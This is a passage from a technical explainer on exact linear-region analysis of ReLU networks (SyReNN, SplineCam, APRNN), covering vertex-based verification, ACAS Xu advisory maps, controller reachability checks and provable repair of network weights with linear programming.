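More computing time doesn't help with a network that isn't piecewise-linear. A smooth curve such as x² has no finite partition into affine pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur found in 2019 that some smooth functions do have one on special regions, but a user can't count on this with a real network. For example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) is curved in general but affine on any line where x₁ − x₂ is constant.

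This rules out standard transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their attention layers take weighted averages of information from different positions in a text, and softmax computes the weights by dividing the exponential of each position's score by the sum of the exponentials. With two positions whose scores differ by s, the first weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a function whose graph has no straight segment. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors in a way that isn't piecewise-linear. If a transformer contains ReLU layers, SyReNN could analyse a block of them separately, but the result would describe that block's internal inputs, not the text a user types.

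Another option is to replace the smooth parts with straight pieces. Humayun and colleagues did this for a small network that uses sines and cosines, with five pieces per period, and saw a negligible effect on its performance. The partition is then exact for the modified network but approximate for the original.

### Later tools

SplineCam, from 2023, does nearly the same job as SyReNN. It also accepts a polygon and goes through the network layer by layer, but it splits polygons differently. For each polygon, it traces all the next layer's lines back to the input plane and computes every point where they cross. It treats the crossings and the segments between them as a graph and searches for closed loops, each of which outlines a new region. Most of the arithmetic runs on GPUs, while the search runs on CPUs.

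The SplineCam paper calls its method the first provably exact way to compute a network's regions and decision boundary over a specified part of the input space. It doesn't cite SyReNN, although Sotoudeh and Thakur had published an exact algorithm for polygons in 2019. SplineCam's advance is that it handles larger networks. Humayun and colleagues analysed VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, after replacing its max-pooling layers with simpler affine ones. On a machine with eight GPUs, they found about 1,000 regions in seven minutes. On a single random layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds, or about 1,000 per second.

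SyReNN's largest GPU run found over 300,000 regions per second. The two programs ran on networks and machines too different for a fair speed comparison, and I know of no test of both on the same network.

SplineCam is also limited to two dimensions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey by three of SplineCam's four developers, leaves extending it efficiently to higher dimensions to future research. The SplineCam paper suggests that one plane may often be enough, at least for statistics such as the average size of a region. Humayun and colleagues placed 20 randomly rotated squares around each of five images. The average region area varied about ten times less between squares than individual areas varied within a square. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because averages vary less than individual values in almost any data.

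Other programs cover the full input space. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) lists more than a dozen methods for finding or counting regions. Several methods start from one region and step across its borders into neighbouring ones until no new regions are left. These include Reachable Polyhedral Marching, by Joseph Vincent and Mac Schwager, and a 2026 method by Blake Gaines and Jinbo Bi.

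Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. With two or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate is intractable under most definitions of a region. These results apply when the number of inputs can grow, so they don't conflict with SyReNN's speed on polygons.

Counts from different tools aren't always comparable either. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in use, and one of their example networks, with two inputs and six ReLU units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. SyReNN cuts wherever a unit changes sign, so it would count 5 regions on a square around the origin, where the network's output has only 3 connected affine pieces. Its counts therefore measure how finely the units divide the plane, and can exceed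 the number of pieces in the output.

The networks can be small when a program lists every region. Joyce and Verschelde tested their method on random networks with two inputs and three to six layers of four to six units. The average number of regions ranged from 42 to 207. Their method also handles skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one.

For image networks, they didn't try to list every region and stored only those that contained a training image. One of these networks had three layers of 32 units and classified greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, only about 7 of the 10,000 test images fell in the same region as any of the 50,000 training images. So even a network of about a hundred units can have so many regions in its full input space that almost every new photograph falls in one with no training image.

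## Verifying and repairing a network from its vertices

An affine function maps a polygon into a convex set exactly when it maps all the polygon's vertices into that set. Every point of the polygon is a weighted average of the vertices, and affine functions preserve weighted averages, so every point maps to a weighted average of the mapped vertices. If the mapped vertices are in the convex set, so are their weighted averages. Conversely, if the whole polygon maps into the set, so do its vertices, because they are part of the polygon.

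Apart from rounding error, evaluating the network at the partition's finitely many vertices is therefore enough to check a property for the infinitely many inputs in the region. The earlier proof that f(x) ≤ 0 on [−1, 2] needed only four points because the numbers up to 0 form a convex set.

The set has to be convex. Suppose we required f(x) to be at most −0.9 or at least −0.1. All four vertices pass, because f is −1 or 0 at each of them, but f(−0.5) = −0.5 fails. "The label is 3" is a convex condition, because it only requires the score for 3 to be at least as high as each of the others. "The label is 3 or 5" is not convex, which causes trouble in one of the repairs below.

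### Maps of the ACAS Xu advisories

Borders between advisories are straight within each linear region of an ACAS Xu map, so a program can find them exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew eight maps, covering four intruder headings, each at a slow and a fast speed.

For comparison, the SyReNN paper runs DeepPoly on the same maps. DeepPoly's bounds over a whole map are too loose to determine the advisory at any point, so the paper divides each map into a grid and runs DeepPoly on each square. The table gives the range of times over the eight maps.

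| Method | 2021 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| SyReNN | 10.2–13.0 s | 0.09–0.12 s |
| DeepPoly, 25 × 25 grid | 8.2–9.8 s | 24.9–27.8 s |
| DeepPoly, 55 × 55 grid | 39.0–46.7 s | 118.3–132.4 s |
| DeepPoly, 100 × 100 grid | 127.5–152.5 s | 389.7–436.9 s |

In 2021, DeepPoly was slightly faster than SyReNN on the coarsest grid but left most of the interesting area undecided. Even the finest grid gave imprecise borders. The two papers used different computers, but DeepPoly took about three times as long in the later one, so most of SyReNN's hundredfold gain probably came from changes to its code. The comparison also uses DeepPoly in an unusual way, since Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that its developers designed it for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many dimensions.

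The maps show three suspicious behaviours. When the intruder is in a band behind the aircraft and to its left, the network advises a weak left turn, which would take the aircraft towards it. Small pockets of "strong left" and "strong right" appear inside areas where the advice is otherwise weak. The border between "strong left" and "strong right" is lopsided, although the situation is symmetrical. A plot from sampled points could easily miss the pockets, because nobody knows in advance how densely to sample.

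### Following a controller through time

A network that controls a machine repeatedly takes the machine's state as input and outputs an action, which leads to a new state. Bounded model checking determines whether the machine can reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to simplified models of an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite, each with a state described by two numbers.

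The pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity. Both start between −0.35 and 0.35, and the pendulum is safe as long as both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The network chooses an acceleration, and an affine formula then gives the next state, so one full step is a piecewise-linear function of the current state. The check repeats these operations:

1. Partition the current set of states into linear regions.
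2. Apply one step to the vertices of each region, which gives the vertices of a new polygon.
3. Check whether any new vertex lies outside the safe square. If none does, use the new polygons as the current set.

The new polygons together contain exactly the states that the pendulum can reach, with no approximation to build up over time.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this with Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, and gave each method an hour per controller.

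| Controller | Steps with SyReNN | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (unsafe state found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex needs a separate query for each number of steps. A query about step 10 involves ten consecutive applications of the network and reuses none of the work for step 9. With SyReNN, step 10 starts from the polygons already found at step 9. A program can also partition the safe square once and reuse that partition at every step, since all the states lie inside the square until a safety violation occurs.

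The pendulum run stopped after about half an hour, when it found a starting state that leads to an unsafe state at step 51. The first 50 steps were safe, so the satellite's 13 steps are weak evidence about what happens later. To guarantee safety for all future time, one would have to show that the reachable states eventually stay inside a set already known to be safe.

The failure was also found in a slightly altered controller, and the original may behave differently. The original pendulum network used tanh, which SyReNN can't handle, so Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with hard tanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range.

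Reluplex is now an old baseline, so the 2019 results don't show how SyReNN would compare with current verifiers. Developers compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every entry on standard cloud hardware. Eight teams entered in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Reusing earlier steps should still help SyReNN against any verifier that starts each query from scratch.

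### Repair as a linear program

A developer who finds a fault can retrain the network on corrected examples, but this doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on inputs between those examples, and it can break behaviour that was correct before. A provable repair changes the weights so that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a region.

Repair is difficult because changing a weight can change both the outputs on a linear region and the region's borders. In f, changing ReLU(x − 1) to ReLU(2x − 1) raises the slope on the last linear region from 0 to 1, but it also moves the region's border from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The vertices therefore move as we try to correct their outputs. An earlier exact method that worked on ordinary weights could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network, even after running for days.

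*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two jobs with a decoupled network, which has two copies of every weight. The network first runs with its activation weights, as an ordinary network would, to determine which units are active. It then runs with its value weights to compute the output. In this second run, a unit passes on its input if it was active in the first run and outputs zero otherwise, whatever the sign of its new input. If the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

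Only the activation weights determine the borders, so changing the value weights doesn't move them. For a fixed input, the output is an affine function of the value weights in any one layer, because the earlier layers supply fixed numbers and each later layer applies a fixed affine function. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns together. With only one layer changing, each requirement at a vertex becomes a linear inequality in the weight changes. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that no change to that layer's value weights satisfies them.

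Suppose we want f(x) to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Let a be the change to the weight in ReLU(x), and let b and c be the changes to the weight and constant in ReLU(x − 1).

| Vertex | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a |
| 1, as part of [0, 1] | −1 | −1 − a |
| 1, as part of [1, 2] | −1 | −1 − a + b + c |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c |

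The smallest solution is a = −0.2 with b = c = 0. The four outputs become −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, so the requirement holds on the whole interval.

The vertex x = 1 appears twice because the output of a decoupled network can jump at a border. If we set b = 1 and leave a and c at zero, the output is −1 just to the left of x = 1 and 0 just to the right. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so a repair can introduce jumps that the original network couldn't have.

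Sotoudeh and Thakur had used the same separation of weights in 2019, but with a weaker solver. It changed one weight at a time, choosing the change that met the requirements at the most vertices. They used five such changes per fault to try to remove the three suspicious behaviours from an ACAS Xu map. The share of requirements met rose from 99.6% to 99.994% for the pockets, from 99.6% to 99.98% for the band and from 88.5% to 97.0% for the lopsided border. The starting figures are high because most of the requirements were to keep the network's existing advice. The patches removed about 98%, 95% and 74% of the failures, respectively. On a map with higher speeds, the third patch also created a small new area of "strong right" where the advice should have been "weak left".

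### What the 2021 repairs achieved

For an ACAS Xu repair with a full guarantee, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose a network known to violate the safety property φ8. The property covers a five-dimensional region, so they repaired ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds for SyReNN's partition.

They then tested the network on points outside the ten slices. It was still correct on all 5,466 points it had gotten right before, and it now corrected 5,176 (about 95%) of the 5,466 earlier violations. It still failed on the other 290, so the network as a whole remained unsafe.

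φ8 accepts either of two advisories, which is not a convex condition. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required, at each vertex, whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. This covers the points between the vertices only if all the vertices of a linear region have the same required advisory, a condition missing from their description of the experiment.

Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small set of examples, ran for 78 minutes without succeeding. It fixed all but 216 of the violations but broke 650 of the 5,466 correct points. Only three of its randomly sampled training points were violations, so it had little to learn from. A version that changed one layer and stopped early finished within three seconds, broke fewer than 1% of the correct points and, when applied to either of the last two layers, fixed every violation in the test set. But it left between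 10 and 50 errors among the sampled repair points, so it provided no guarantee.

The second experiment used a digit classifier that correctly classified 96.5% of clean images but only 19.5% of foggy ones. Each line ran from a clean image to its foggy version, and the repaired network had to assign the correct label along the entire line. Each cell below gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on clean images, the percentage points gained on foggy images outside the repair set, and the time.

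| Lines | Repair of layer 2 | Repair of layer 3 | Fine-tuning, better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 / 115 s | 5.7 / 32.1 / 1.7 s | 8.3 / 27.5 / 0.6 s |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 / 167 s | 5.5 / 38.3 / 3.7 s | 3.8 / 51.0 / 0.4 s |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 / 269 s | 5.9 / 44.5 / 8.0 s | 4.7 / 55.8 / 0.8 s |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 / 656 s | 5.9 / 46.0 / 18.4 s | 3.2 / 60.0 / 1.6 s |

With 25 or more lines, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings gained more accuracy on foggy images than either repair, and lost less on clean images than the repair of layer 3. But with a higher learning rate, it lost between 31 and 56 points on clean images, and on 50 lines it failed altogether. Provable repair has no such settings to tune, and it guarantees the label at every level of fog on the chosen lines. A developer who only wants better average accuracy on foggy digits may prefer fine-tuning.

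For a finite list of inputs, the linear program needs no partition and also works with smooth activation functions. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to correct SqueezeNet, an image classifier, on 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered it by 13 to 15 points. The solver also proved that two of the ten layers could not be repaired on their own.

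Standard software can't run a decoupled network directly, and a simple implementation does twice the computation. But if a repair changes only the last layer and no ReLU follows it, a developer could store the result as an ordinary network, because that layer's weights don't affect which units are active. This is true of the repaired ACAS Xu network.

### Repair without a partition

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, including Thakur, 2023) presents APRNN, a program that keeps the ordinary form of the network whichever layers it changes. APRNN lets the borders move but keeps them out of the specified shapes. For each shape, it picks a reference point and records which units are active there. It then requires every unit to have the same sign at all the shape's vertices as at that point, which again gives linear inequalities in the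 weights. When these hold, the entire shape lies in one linear region, so checking its original vertices is enough.

APRNN therefore doesn't need SyReNN's partition and isn't limited to two dimensions. Tao and colleagues used it to repair 24 five-dimensional boxes of ACAS Xu inputs in 56 seconds. The 2021 method can't handle such boxes, so they gave it 1,368 sample points. It took 848 seconds, and the resulting network still violated the requirements inside the boxes. On test points outside the boxes, APRNN fixed all the violations, while the older method fixed 92.58%. APRNN damaged correct behaviour on slightly more points (0.60% against 0.45%).

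APRNN then repaired the network on all the inputs covered by its five safety properties. These inputs were divided into 27,600 small shapes, and the repair took 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies the five properties everywhere they apply, which is a much stronger guarantee than repairing ten slices could give.

The new method is also more practical for large image classifiers. It corrected 50 images at a time on ResNet152 and VGG19, which have 60 and 144 million parameters, while the older method ran out of memory. When correcting 100 foggy images on smaller digit networks, the older method was faster in two of three cases but lost more accuracy on clean images in all three.

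APRNN's requirement is stricter than necessary, since a network can behave correctly on a shape without being affine there. Forcing each shape into one linear region removes any finer detail the network had learned inside it. It also means a failed run doesn't prove that no repair exists, and the user may succeed with different reference points or layers.
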